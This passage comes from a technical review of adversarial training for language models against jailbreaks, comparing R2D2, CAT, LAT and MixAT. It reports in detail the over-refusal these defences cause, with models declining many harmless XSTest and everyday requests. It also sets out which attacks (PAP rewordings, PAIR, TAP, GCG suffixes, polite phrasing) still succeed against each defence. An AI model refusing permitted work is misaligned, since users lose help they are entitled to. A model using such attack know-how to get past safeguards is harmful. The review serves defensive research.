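| GCG on CAT, retrained | 5 | 12.5% | 4–27% |
| PAP on R2D2 | 26 | 65% | 48–79% |
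| At least one attack on CAT, released | 28 | 70% | 53–83% |
| At least one attack on R2D2 | 31 | 77.5% | 62–89% |

(For zero successes, a one-sided 95% limit would be about 7% instead of 9%.)

The intervals for GCG overlap, so these tests only weakly support the claim that R2D2 resists suffixes better than CAT. The difference between 70% and 77.5% is three requests, so it doesn't establish which method is more robust overall. CAT's advantage against PAP is clearer, because it appears in every comparison between the two methods.

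The confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. The attacks also vary between runs, because GCG samples its candidate swaps at random and PAIR and TAP use language models whose outputs differ each time. To measure this variation, the retesters attacked the released CAT model three times with the same methods and 40 requests.

| Run | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | At least one |
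|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 55% |
| Average | 31.7% | 39.2% | 21.7% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 55% |

PAIR succeeded on 17 requests in the first run and 2 in the third. If luck affected each request separately, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 6.5 percentage points, but it was 19. The strength of the whole attack must have changed between runs, perhaps because the attacking model behaved differently. *MixAT* suggests that a moderately robust model like this one stops weak attacks but not strong ones, so its score depends on whether an unreliable method happens to produce weak or strong attacks. PAIR succeeded on nearly every request against the original Zephyr in all three runs, and those scores varied much less.

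*MixAT* uses the first run for its main comparison, which was the worst for CAT. A larger test, on all 240 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright, gave a result closer to the average across runs. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of the requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 62%. That test left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, but both had rarely worked on CAT. About 55% is therefore a better estimate than 70% of the success rate for an attacker who runs each method once. An attacker who repeats the whole process will do better, since any run may succeed.

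R2D2's results under PAIR are the most contradictory. Xhonneux and colleagues give PAIR's success rate as 40% in their text and 60% in their table, while the retest measured 7.5%, all for the same public model. When the retest used 40 harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of them, almost as many as the 90% it achieved on the original, undefended Zephyr. At least one of four methods (direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR) worked on 95% of the XSTest requests for both R2D2 and the original Zephyr, compared with 35% for the released CAT model and 50% for the retrained one.

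The wording of the requests may explain much of this. HarmBench uses commands and XSTest mostly uses questions, and R2D2 seems to have learnt to refuse commands in particular. CAT also trained on HarmBench requests, so the training data can't fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the low success rates of PAIR and TAP against R2D2 on HarmBench don't show that it resists rewordings in general.

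The retesters normally trained and tested models with 4-bit weights. When they trained Zephyr with CAT without this compression, the at-least-one rate rose from 67.5% to 87.5%, and it reached 90% when they also tested the model uncompressed. PAP's success rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. Random variation could explain some of the increase, but a developer who deploys a model at full precision shouldn't rely on robustness figures for a compressed one.

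### Can an embedding attack replace GCG in testing?

Embedding attacks would let developers test a model in seconds instead of hours, but the evidence for using them is mainly the 0.99 correlation that Xhonneux and colleagues found between the losses under GCG and the embedding attack.

The sample size of four follows from the p-value of 0.0075. The usual test converts a correlation r among n models into

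$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.99, the p-value would be about 0.09 with three models, 0.01 with four, 0.001 with five and 0.00002 with seven. With four models the formula simplifies to p = 1 − r, so a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. No other number of models fits, even allowing for rounding.

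The four models are all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to nearly 1, and damaged models may account for part of the correlation. The result makes it plausible that the embedding attack can rank different settings of the same method, but it is little evidence that the attack can compare CAT with R2D2, or Gemma with Llama.

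Across the three repeated runs on the CAT version of Zephyr, GCG succeeded 6% of the time on average and TAP 39%. A developer who tested that model only with GCG, or with an attack that used less compute and predicted GCG's result exactly, would miss the main weakness of continuous training and conclude that the model was nearly safe.

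## What does each kind of training cost in over-refusal and capability?

Both kinds of training make models refuse many harmless requests. Zephyr-7B answers 99% of XSTest's harmless requests before adversarial training, about half after CAT, and about a third after R2D2. Scores on knowledge tests fall by only a few points, but those tests usually leave out the formatting in which the models refuse.

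### Lowering the ASR by refusing more

The ASR counts harmful answers, so a model can lower it by answering less often. If a model that used to answer 85% of direct harmful requests begins to refuse 60% of all prompts at random, its ASR on those requests falls to 34%. The model hasn't learnt anything about harm, and it also refuses 60% of harmless requests. Training has taught a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only if it reduces answers to harmful requests by a larger proportion than answers to harmless ones.

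R2D2 and CAT both pass this test. *MixAT* reports that direct harmful requests succeeded 85% of the time against Zephyr, 7.5% against R2D2 and 2.5% against the released CAT model. R2D2 therefore gives about 9% as many harmful answers as Zephyr, but it also gives only 34% as many answers to XSTest's harmless requests. For CAT, the figures are 3% and 51%. R2D2 does much worse when the attacker rewords the request. PAP, which rewords requests, got harmful answers to 65% of HarmBench's harmful requests, even though R2D2 refuses two thirds of XSTest's harmless ones.

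### Scores on Zephyr-7B

The table gives the share of harmless requests that each version of Zephyr answers and its capability scores. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, split into easy and challenging parts. The last column repeats the at-least-one ASR for comparison.

| Version | XSTest | Harmless | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench (of 10) | At-least-one ASR |
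|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 81.0% | 55.2% | 6.1 | 100% |
| R2D2, released | 33.6% | 30% | 56.1% | 80.1% | 52.9% | 5.0 | 77.5% |
| CAT, released | 50.8% | 97.5% | 54.8% | 78.2% | 51.1% | 5.6 | 70% |
| CAT, retrained | 50.0% | 95% | 54.5% | 78.2% | 50.5% | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| LAT with KL penalty | 93.2% | 95% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 34.5% | 6.2 | 97.5% |
| LAT with fine-tuning | 38.4% | 45% | 22.9% | 31.7% | 23.2% | 5.4 | 52.5% |

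R2D2 and CAT differ most on Harmless, which puts innocent requests into HarmBench's blunt commands. CAT answers nearly all of them and R2D2 fewer than a third. Both do badly on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. On this model, CAT seems to have become oversensitive to vocabulary, and R2D2 to both vocabulary and grammar. (When Xhonneux and colleagues ran Harmless on the same R2D2 model, it answered 42.5%, or five more requests out of 40.)

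The LAT version with the KL penalty is compliant but barely robust. The other version, which uses fine-tuning, is more robust but refuses most XSTest prompts. *MixAT* reports that LAT was hard to tune on Zephyr because compliance and ARC scores fell noticeably whenever robustness rose.

LAT hurts ARC scores more than conversation scores. The KL version lost about 31 points on ARC-Easy but did slightly better than the untrained model on MT-Bench. The version with fine-tuning does little better than guessing on ARC but matches CAT in conversation. This may be because LAT's utility term uses conversations, so it protects the model's behaviour in chats but not on the bare text normally used for ARC questions.

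### Scores on other models

CAT's over-refusal is similar on larger and newer models. LAT, here always with the KL penalty, refuses less.

| Model and training | XSTest | Harmless | MMLU | MT-Bench (of 10) | At-least-one ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | 98.0% | 100% | 60.8% | 7.3 | 90% |
| CAT | 48.4% | 65% | 58.0% | 6.6 | 82.5% |
| LAT, released | 63.6% | 100% | 58.3% | 6.7 | 40% |
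| LAT, retrained | 84.4% | 97.5% | 55.9% | 7.2 | 67.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 99.2% | 100% | 77.7% | 8.5 | 100% |
| CAT | 52.4% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 7.2 | 92.5% |
| LAT, retrained | 78.8% | 95% | 72.7% | 8.3 | 75% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 98.8% | 100% | 81.1% | 8.5 | 100% |
| CAT | 42.0% | 92.5% | 79.7% | 7.2 | 82.5% |

On Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the LAT models are both more robust than the CAT models and more willing to answer harmless requests, so gains in robustness don't come with a fixed loss of compliance. But the LAT models lose more on some capability tests. The retrained LAT version of Llama 3 fell from 79.1% to 57.9% on ARC-Easy, while CAT left that score unchanged.

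Xhonneux and colleagues found similar losses in capability in their own tests. On average across their five models, CAT lowered MMLU by 2 percentage points and MT-Bench by about 1 point out of 10, so it affects conversation more than recall of facts.

CAPO, which uses no utility data, did no more damage than CAT overall. On Phi-3-Mini, both methods lowered MMLU from 69.4% to about 67%, and MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 7.5 with CAPO and 7.4 with CAT. The model trained with CAPO answered 90% of the Harmless requests, compared with 65% for the one trained with CAT. On Gemma, both trained models answered every Harmless request but lost more than a point on MT-Bench.

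### Tests that leave out the chat template

Chatbot software wraps each user message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. A chat model learns to converse and refuse largely in this format. MMLU and ARC usually present their questions without it, and ARC's scoring compares the probabilities of the possible answers instead of asking the model to write one. A model can therefore do well on these tests and still refuse the same questions in a chat.

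Xhonneux and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing safety with the chat template and capability without it, since users can't switch the template off for ordinary questions. With the template on, they asked each model 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. R2D2 refused 308 of the 5,700 (5.4%) and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 (3.8%), while Zephyr without adversarial training refused none.

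Refusals were apparently counted by searching for the word "Sorry", so the count may miss refusals worded differently. CAT produced far fewer refusals on the other models tested, with 20 each on Mistral and Phi-3-Mini and 5 on Gemma. CAPO produced 2 on Phi-3-Mini and none on Gemma.

*MixAT* measures the scores themselves in both formats:

| Zephyr-7B version | MMLU, without → with template | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
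|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.2% → 55.6% | 81.0% → 74.8% | 55.2% → 50.9% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% → 47.8% | 80.1% → 71.8% | 52.9% → 42.1% |
| CAT, released | 54.8% → 55.2% | 78.2% → 69.4% | 51.1% → 43.9% |

Without the chat template, R2D2's MMLU score is almost the same as the untrained model's, but with it the score is 7.8 points lower. Refusals probably explain less than half of this gap, because a model that answers 56% of questions correctly would lose only about 3 points by refusing 5.4% of them. R2D2 may also answer less accurately in the chat format, or the two research groups may have set up their tests differently.

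CAT's MMLU score is about the same in both formats, despite its 217 refusals. With the template on, its ARC scores trail the untrained model's by 5.4 points instead of 2.8 on the easy part and by 7.0 instead of 4.1 on the challenging part. The standard tests therefore understate the capability loss from both methods, and on MMLU they miss nearly all of R2D2's.

### Polite wording

R2D2 is also sensitive to polite wording in harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?". They attribute this to the training data, in which harmful requests tend to be commands. R2D2 can lower its training loss partly by recognising commands, but it then refuses harmless commands and is more likely to comply with polite harmful requests.

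However, grammar explains only part of R2D2's behaviour. The polite HarmBench requests succeeded 52.5% of the time on the undefended Zephyr, far more often than on R2D2. The two rates should have been about the same if R2D2 had reacted only to commands. R2D2 also refuses most of XSTest's harmless requests, which are mainly questions.

Tests of usefulness therefore need to include commands as well as questions. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that wording also explains why R2D2 can look useful on MT-Bench, which uses the chat template but doesn't phrase its requests the way HarmBench does.

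### R2D2 at different stages of training

The balance between robustness and over-refusal also changes during training. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the Mistral-7B base model with R2D2 for 500 updates and tested it along the way. For comparison, they trained a second copy on UltraChat alone, with no harmful requests. Both runs used LoRA adapters and the same random seed.

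One robustness test used the same set of GCG prompts at every checkpoint, so that any change in the success rate came from the model. The other used new, adaptive GCG and AutoDAN attacks against three of the R2D2 checkpoints, with 400 HarmBench requests each time.

They also measured refusals on XSTest and gave the models 60 harmless tasks in areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. Three people rated each answer as fully helpful, partly helpful or useless, without knowing which checkpoint had produced it.

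| Updates | Replayed GCG | Adaptive GCG | Adaptive AutoDAN | XSTest requests refused | Fully helpful answers | At least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | – | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 25% | 61.3% | 27% | 22.8% | 25% | 86.7% |
| 500, UltraChat only | 57.8% | – | – | 7.6% | 21.7% | 100% |

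After 50 updates, the model resists every attack, including the adaptive ones, but it also refuses all 250 harmless XSTest requests and all 60 everyday tasks. As training continues, it becomes more helpful, but the attacks start to work. By the end, it gives about as many fully helpful answers as the model trained only on UltraChat, though it still refuses 13% of the everyday tasks. Adaptive GCG then succeeds on 61.3% of harmful requests.

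This order probably arises because refusing everything quickly lowers the toward and away losses. The utility loss then gradually trains the model to answer again. R2D2's five GCG steps per update may be too few to find the weaknesses that appear as the model relearns to answer. Lan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Replayed attacks make the later checkpoints look much more robust than they are. After 250 updates, the replayed attacks succeed only 3.5% of the time, about a twelfth as often as adaptive GCG. R2D2 is clearly safer against replayed attacks than the model trained only on UltraChat, but Lan and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks on the UltraChat model, so it isn't clear how much protection R2D2 still provides at the end.

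The released R2D2 model seems to balance robustness and over-refusal better than Lan and colleagues' version. Both the released model and their checkpoint at 250 updates refuse 66.4% of XSTest, but GCG failed in all 40 of *MixAT*'s attempts against the released model. Lan and colleagues trained one model with one seed, and their results may depend on the adapters and the length of the run. Their results are good evidence that an R2D2 run can pass through a stage of refusing everything, but weaker evidence about how other R2D2 runs end.

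### One internal control for both kinds of refusal

Lan and colleagues also examined the model's activations to see whether it could refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They took the difference between its average activations on harmful prompts and on safe prompts, which gives a direction in activation space that separates the two kinds of prompt. They computed many such directions at different layers and token positions, then chose one that affected refusal without changing the model's output on safe prompts too much.

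They then removed this direction while the model was generating text. If u is a vector of length 1 along the direction and h is an activation, removing it means replacing h with

$$h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

so that nothing along u remains. They also tried removing three related directions at once. The table shows the effect on the model after 500 updates.

| Directions removed | Replayed GCG | XSTest requests refused | Fully helpful answers | At least partly helpful |
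|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 22.8% | 25% | 86.7% |
| One | 0.3% | 36.4% | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| Three | 0% | 96.8% | 3.3% | 38.3% |

Removing the directions stopped the attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The same small part of the model's activations therefore affects both, and Lan and colleagues found no way to control its responses to harmful requests alone. In the model trained only on UltraChat, removing three directions lowered the attack success rate from 57.8% to 48.8% and barely changed the XSTest results.

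Removing one direction looks like a fairly good tradeoff in the table, but only the results on replayed attacks support this. GCG suffixes depend on precise details of the model, so changing its activations might break old suffixes without making new ones harder to find.

The experiment also shows that a model can stop refusing without giving useful answers. At 50 updates, removing three directions reduced XSTest refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer to the everyday tasks was empty or nonsensical.

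### Variation between training runs

XSTest scores can vary widely between runs of the same method. *MixAT* trains Zephyr three times with its own mixed method, changing only the random seed. The three models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. All three had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5%, and their average scores on the multiple-choice tests differed by less than a point.

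The three models therefore reached the same measured robustness with very different amounts of over-refusal. The test adds little variation, because the models answer without random sampling. The choice of requests does not explain the differences either, since all three models received the same 250. *MixAT* leaves the cause to future work.

If other methods vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, slightly more than the 17-point XSTest gap between R2D2 and the released CAT model. But CAT seems more stable, since four separately trained CAT versions of Zephyr, including one on a shorter schedule and one without 4-bit compression, all scored between 45.6% and 50.8%. For R2D2, *MixAT* reports only the released model's score. The XSTest gap between the two methods is therefore uncertain, but the 67.5-point gap on Harmless is too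 large to be explained by ordinary variation.

### What causes the over-refusal?

The released R2D2 and CAT models differ in too many other ways to tell whether training on discrete attacks caused R2D2's low compliance. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral-7B, while CAT started from the finished Zephyr chat model. They also used different away losses and had training runs of different lengths.

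Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison on the Llama 2 chat model is fairer because they used the same data, with its varied refusals, for every method. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted how many each model answered.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 97.6% | 6.3 |
| Refusal training without attacks | 93.6% | 6.3 |
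| R2D2 | 93.8% | 5.7 |
| Embedding attacks | 94.4% | 6.2 |
| Embedding attacks and LAT | 96.2% | 5.9 |

The differences in compliance between the four methods could easily be chance, since the standard errors for the trained models are 1.6 to 3.5 points. Even training without attacks lowered compliance about as much as R2D2 did. These results are good evidence that discrete attacks don't necessarily cause more over-refusal than continuous ones.

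The test is easier than XSTest, though. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT version of Llama 3 answered 99.8% of these requests, while the released model answered only 63.6% of those in XSTest. Their test may therefore fail to detect oversensitivity to alarming words.

The varied refusals in their data might explain why R2D2 did so much better here than on Zephyr, where it was trained on a single fixed refusal. But CAT also trains on a fixed refusal, and its versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral answered 95% to 100% of the Harmless requests, so a fixed refusal isn't enough by itself to make a model refuse harmless requests. The starting model matters too, since CAT scored 65% on Phi-3-Mini and Llama3-8B. An experiment that changed only the refusal sentence would show more clearly how much its wording matters.

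The wording of the harmful training requests seems to have a larger effect. *MixAT* includes a version of Zephyr trained only on PAP rewordings, without continuous attacks, which answered 94% of XSTest. A model trained with CAT on a similarly short schedule answered 45.6%. The two models' at-least-one ASRs were almost equal, at 77.5% and 75%.

This large apparent advantage for discrete attacks may come from the requests used in training. XSTest consists of short, plain requests, and the model trained on rewordings was never trained to refuse plain harmful requests. When the training added continuous attacks to the same rewordings, still without plain requests, the XSTest score was 93.6%, so continuous attacks alone don't make a model refuse XSTest's requests. The over-refusal seems to come from training a model to refuse plain harmful requests, perhaps in combination with the attack. Training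 on plain requests without any attack would show whether the attack contributes, but *MixAT* has no such run.

The choice of loss also affects over-refusal. CAPO and CAT use the same kind of attack and the same refusal sentence, yet Phi-3-Mini answered more harmless commands after CAPO than after CAT. This may be because CAPO's loss sets a finite target for refusal, or because CAPO used a smaller attack radius on that model. With LAT on Zephyr, replacing fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised XSTest compliance from 38.4% to 93.2%, but much of that difference may be because the KL version gained little resistance to attacks.

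The lower conversation scores probably come more from the utility data than from the attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.5 to 7.2 both with CAT and with training on rewordings alone. The two methods also scored nearly the same as each other on Qwen2.5-32B and on Zephyr. Both train the model to imitate UltraChat. LAT with the KL penalty doesn't, and it kept Qwen2.5-14B at 8.3.

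A developer can also adjust the balance after training, because the LoRA adapters are separate from the original weights. *MixAT* multiplies the adapters' contribution by a factor λ:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

Here W₀ is an original weight matrix and AB is the change learnt in training. At λ = 0 the model is Zephyr before this training, and at λ = 1 it is the fully trained version. For both CAT and the mixed method, raising λ lowered the attack success rate. Below 1 this did little harm to usefulness, but above 1 the models began to refuse many more harmless requests. Some over-refusal therefore comes from scaling up the learnt change too much, and a developer can look for a better λ without retraining the model.

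## Does adding a few discrete attacks to continuous training pay?

Adding reworded requests to continuous training costs a few dollars per run and makes models much more robust, but most models then refuse more harmless requests than they do after CAT. Adding GCG suffixes too makes training about eight times as expensive, for a smaller and less certain gain. Most of the evidence comes from *MixAT*, and tests by other groups in 2026 support only part of it.

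### How MixAT combines the two attacks

CAT's attacks always start from the original wording of a harmful request, while MixAT starts some of its attacks from a rewording. For each batch, with probability α (0.5 by default), MixAT rewords the harmful requests using randomly chosen PAP strategies, then runs CAT's ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the new text. Otherwise, it runs the same ten steps on the original requests. MixAT takes its harmful requests, losses and stock refusal from CAT.

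On the reworded batches, the set of permitted attacks is

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in R(x)} S_{\text{cont}}(x')$$

which puts one ball of shifts around every rewording x′. A shift of zero gives the rewording itself, so the set includes text that a user could type.

DualAT, a variant in the same paper, uses both attacks but never together. Each batch contains either rewordings without a shift or plain requests with one:

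$$S_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=R(x)\,\cup\, S_{\text{cont}}(x)$$

*MixAT* illustrates jailbreaks with a question about how to steal books from a library, which an attacker might reword by adding that it is for a school project. CAT shifts the embeddings of the plain question, while training on PAP alone uses the school-project version unchanged. DualAT does one or the other, and MixAT also shifts the embeddings of the school-project version.

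The argument for combining the attacks is that together they move a request further from the original than either does alone. *MixAT* supports this by comparing the vectors of six versions of one request, which is very little data. The version with both a rewording and a shift was the least similar to the original. In another example from the paper, adding a shift to a rewording that had already worked made Llama 3 repeat "the" over and over instead of giving a harmful answer, so the combined attack isn't always stronger.

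### Results on six models

Each table cell gives the at-least-one ASR, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answers. The attacks are the same as in the 2025 retest, and all the CAT models are retrained versions.

| Model | CAT | PAP only | DualAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% / 50.0% | 77.5% / 94.0% | 22.5% / 47.2% | 15% / 74.0% | 7.5% / 56.4% |
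| Llama3-8B | 82.5% / 48.4% | 70% / 84.4% | 37.5% / 32.8% | 25% / 40.0% | 15% / 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% / 52.4% | 85% / 71.6% | – | 15% / 40.4% | 5% / 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% / 42.0% | 100% / 92.0% | – | 7.5% / 47.2% | – |
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.5% / 73.2% | 67.5% / 92.4% | – | 12.5% / 59.2% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 95% / 68.8% | 100% / 85.2% | – | 52.5% / 55.2% | – |

MixAT's at-least-one ASR is 42.5 to 77.5 points lower than CAT's on every model. These gaps are too large to be sampling error. In the larger test on 240 requests, which didn't include GCG, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MixAT (95% interval roughly 4% to 11%), compared with 56.2% against CAT. MixAT also does better without 4-bit compression, with a rate of 22.5% on Zephyr compared with 90% for CAT.

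*MixAT* claims in its abstract an at-least-one ASR below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Without GCG examples in training, four of the six models stay below 20%. GCG alone still succeeded 40% of the time against Mistral-7B trained this way, about as often as against the CAT-trained version (37.5%).

Training on PAP rewordings alone gives much weaker protection. Against the Zephyr model trained this way, GCG succeeded 55% of the time, human-written jailbreaks 57.5%, and even plain harmful requests 17.5%. On Qwen2.5-32B, this training seems to have made some attacks more effective. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%, and GCG's from 70% to 80%.

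On Llama3-8B, most of MixAT's improvement over CAT comes from simply using both attacks, as DualAT does. DualAT more than halved CAT's at-least-one ASR, to 37.5%, and MixAT lowered it further, to 25%. MixAT's advantage over DualAT was against PAIR, which succeeded 25% of the time on the DualAT model and 2.5% on the MixAT model. GCG worked about equally well on both.

MixAT also has drawbacks. Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests before training and 40% after MixAT. Four of the six models answered fewer of these requests after MixAT than after CAT. MixAT also reduced conversational quality more than CAT did on some models. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B scored 6.2 after MixAT and 7.2 after CAT, and Llama3-8B scored 5.6 after MixAT and 6.6 after CAT. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

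More frequent refusals don't fully explain the robustness. MixAT reduces the number of harmless XSTest requests that Llama3-8B answers to 41% of its earlier level, and the number of harmful requests on which attacks succeed to 28%. Training therefore reduces harmful answers more than harmless ones, but not by much. The result is far better on Zephyr, where the figures are 75% and 15%.

### How many rewordings does it take?

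*MixAT* varies α on Zephyr-7B. Every run uses the same short schedule of about 300 updates, so the first row is a shortened version of CAT.

| Share of reworded batches (α) | MixAT: at-least-one ASR | MixAT: XSTest answered | DualAT: at-least-one ASR | DualAT: XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 45.6% | 75% | 45.6% |
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 48.0% |
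| 0.3 | 10% | 41.2% | 65% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 59.2% | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 74.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 45.6% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 62.8% | 15% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 86.4% | 20% | 60.4% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 94.0% |

MixAT gets most of the gain from rewording just a tenth of the harmful examples (α = 0.1). That is about 240 reworded examples in the whole run, if MixAT keeps CAT's eight harmful examples per batch. At this setting, PAP's success rate fell from 47.5% to 12.5%, TAP's from 30% to 10% and PAIR's from 25% to 2.5%.

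Beyond that, the results go up and down without a clear trend, and the best value of α is uncertain. MixAT had a lower at-least-one ASR than DualAT at eight of the nine intermediate values, averaging about 14% compared with 38%. This is better evidence than any single pair of runs for putting the shift on top of the rewording.

At α = 1, MixAT did better than the default on both measures, with a 12.5% at-least-one ASR and 93.6% of XSTest answered. But at this setting it never trains on plain harmful requests, and three of 40 (7.5%) succeeded, compared with none at the default. That difference is only three requests, and XSTest scores vary a lot between seeds, so α = 1 is worth comparing with the default over several runs on several models.

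### Fresh attacks and stored ones

MixAT computes its attacks against the model as it changes. In a static version, *MixAT* generates all the attacks once, on the untrained model, and reuses them throughout training. The at-least-one ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. (The paper's text gives 52.5% for the static Llama model.)

PAP rewords requests without using the target model, so the increase probably comes from using old embedding shifts, though a smaller variety of rewordings could also contribute. The static Llama model was more useful than the dynamic one, answering 56% of XSTest instead of 40% and scoring 6.1 instead of 5.6 on MT-Bench. But it complied with 12.5% of plain harmful requests, while the dynamic model complied with none.

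Storing the continuous attacks would save little money, because a MixAT run on Zephyr costs only about $2 more than training on PAP rewordings with no continuous attack.

### The price of the discrete attacks

A MixAT run on Zephyr costs $11.20 on two A100s, while a CAT run costs $20 on the same hardware. MixAT is cheaper only because it runs for 300 updates instead of 760. Each MixAT update takes longer, about 48 seconds compared with 32 for CAT, probably because the rewordings are longer than the plain requests. Generating the rewordings adds less than $1 per run.

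Comparing runs of equal length isolates the cost of the rewordings. At CAT's cost per update, 300 updates would cost about $7.90, so the rewordings add roughly $3. They lower the at-least-one ASR from 75% to 15%. By the same calculation, they add $8 to $9 on Llama3-8B and the two Qwen models.

GCG examples take much more compute to generate. This version of MixAT starts 10% of its attacks from a request with a GCG suffix, 45% from a PAP rewording and 45% from a plain request, then adds a continuous attack to each. Each GCG search runs for 100 steps, a fifth of the number used in testing. The table shows the change from adding the GCG examples.

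| | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s used | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Training time | 2 h 05 min → 16 h | 1 h 40 min → 12 h 50 min | 3 h → 24 h 15 min |
| Cost | $10.60 → $80.20 | $8.30 → $64.20 | $30.20 → $242.70 |
| Increase in time | 7.7× | 7.7× | 8.1× |
| GCG success rate | 12.5% → 2.5% | 22.5% → 2.5% | 5% → 2.5% |
| At-least-one ASR | 15% → 7.5% | 25% → 15% | 15% → 5% |
| Fewer requests broken, out of 40 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
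| XSTest answered | 74.0% → 56.4% | 40.0% → 47.6% | 40.4% → 46.8% |

Protecting each additional request costs about $23 on Zephyr, $14 on Llama3-8B and $53 on Qwen2.5-14B. These are small sums for a company, but the eightfold increase would matter to a developer who trains a much larger model on many more attacks.

The evidence that GCG examples help is strongest for Llama3-8B, where the number of successful GCG attacks fell from nine to one. On Zephyr, three runs in the α sweep also reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% without GCG examples, so the improvement may be ordinary variation between runs. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG succeeded on only one fewer request. At least half of the improvement there must have been against PAIR and TAP, which the GCG examples were not meant to address.

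GCG adds many hours to MixAT's training because each search runs for 100 steps. MixAT uses GCG on a tenth of its 300 batches, with eight harmful examples per batch, which makes 240 searches, or 24,000 steps. The 13 hours and 55 minutes this adds on Zephyr work out to 2.1 seconds per step, a plausible speed for an H200. R2D2 instead improves each suffix by only five steps at a time and stores it for later. Nobody has tested MixAT with this approach, but it would cut the extra time to about 42 minutes, although the suffixes would be weaker.

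### Cost, robustness and compliance on Zephyr-7B

The next table lists each method's training cost, worked out earlier, alongside its results. CAT and LAT are the retrained versions. *MixAT* gives a single cost for LAT, so the table uses it for both versions.

| Method | Cost of one run | At-least-one ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | $192.00 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | $20.00 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
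| LAT with KL penalty | $8.30 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT with fine-tuning | $8.30 | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| PAP only | $8.90 | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | $11.20 | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | $80.20 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

MixAT beats R2D2 and CAT on all three measures. CAT, MixAT with GCG, and LAT with fine-tuning also beat R2D2 on all three. No method in the table beats any of the five methods besides R2D2 and CAT on all three measures, but three of those five have serious weaknesses. LAT with the KL penalty is hardly more robust than the untrained model, GCG still succeeds more than half the time against the PAP-only version, and LAT with fine-tuning scores below random guessing on MMLU. That leaves MixAT, with or without GCG, as the practical choice on this model.

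MixAT's advantage over CAT in compliance on Zephyr is fairly secure, because all three MixAT seeds answered more of XSTest than any CAT version. But the advantage doesn't carry over to most other models. MixAT also beats CAT on all three measures on Qwen2.5-32B, but on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B it is more robust and answers fewer harmless requests. LAT is a serious alternative on those two models. On Qwen2.5-14B, LAT costs $11.30, compared with $30.20 for MixAT, and answers 78.8% of XSTest, compared with 40.4%, but its at-least-one ASR is 75%, compared with 15%.

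### PAP in both training and testing

These tests come from the paper that introduced MixAT, and MixAT trains on PAP, one of the attacks tested. Its score of 0% against PAP on Zephyr, Llama3-8B and both Qwen models is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new attacks.

But the overlap can't explain the whole gap between MixAT and CAT. PAP never succeeded against MixAT on those four models, so removing it from the list would leave MixAT's at-least-one ASR unchanged. CAT's would still be at least 55% to 72.5%, depending on the model, because PAIR alone succeeds that often.

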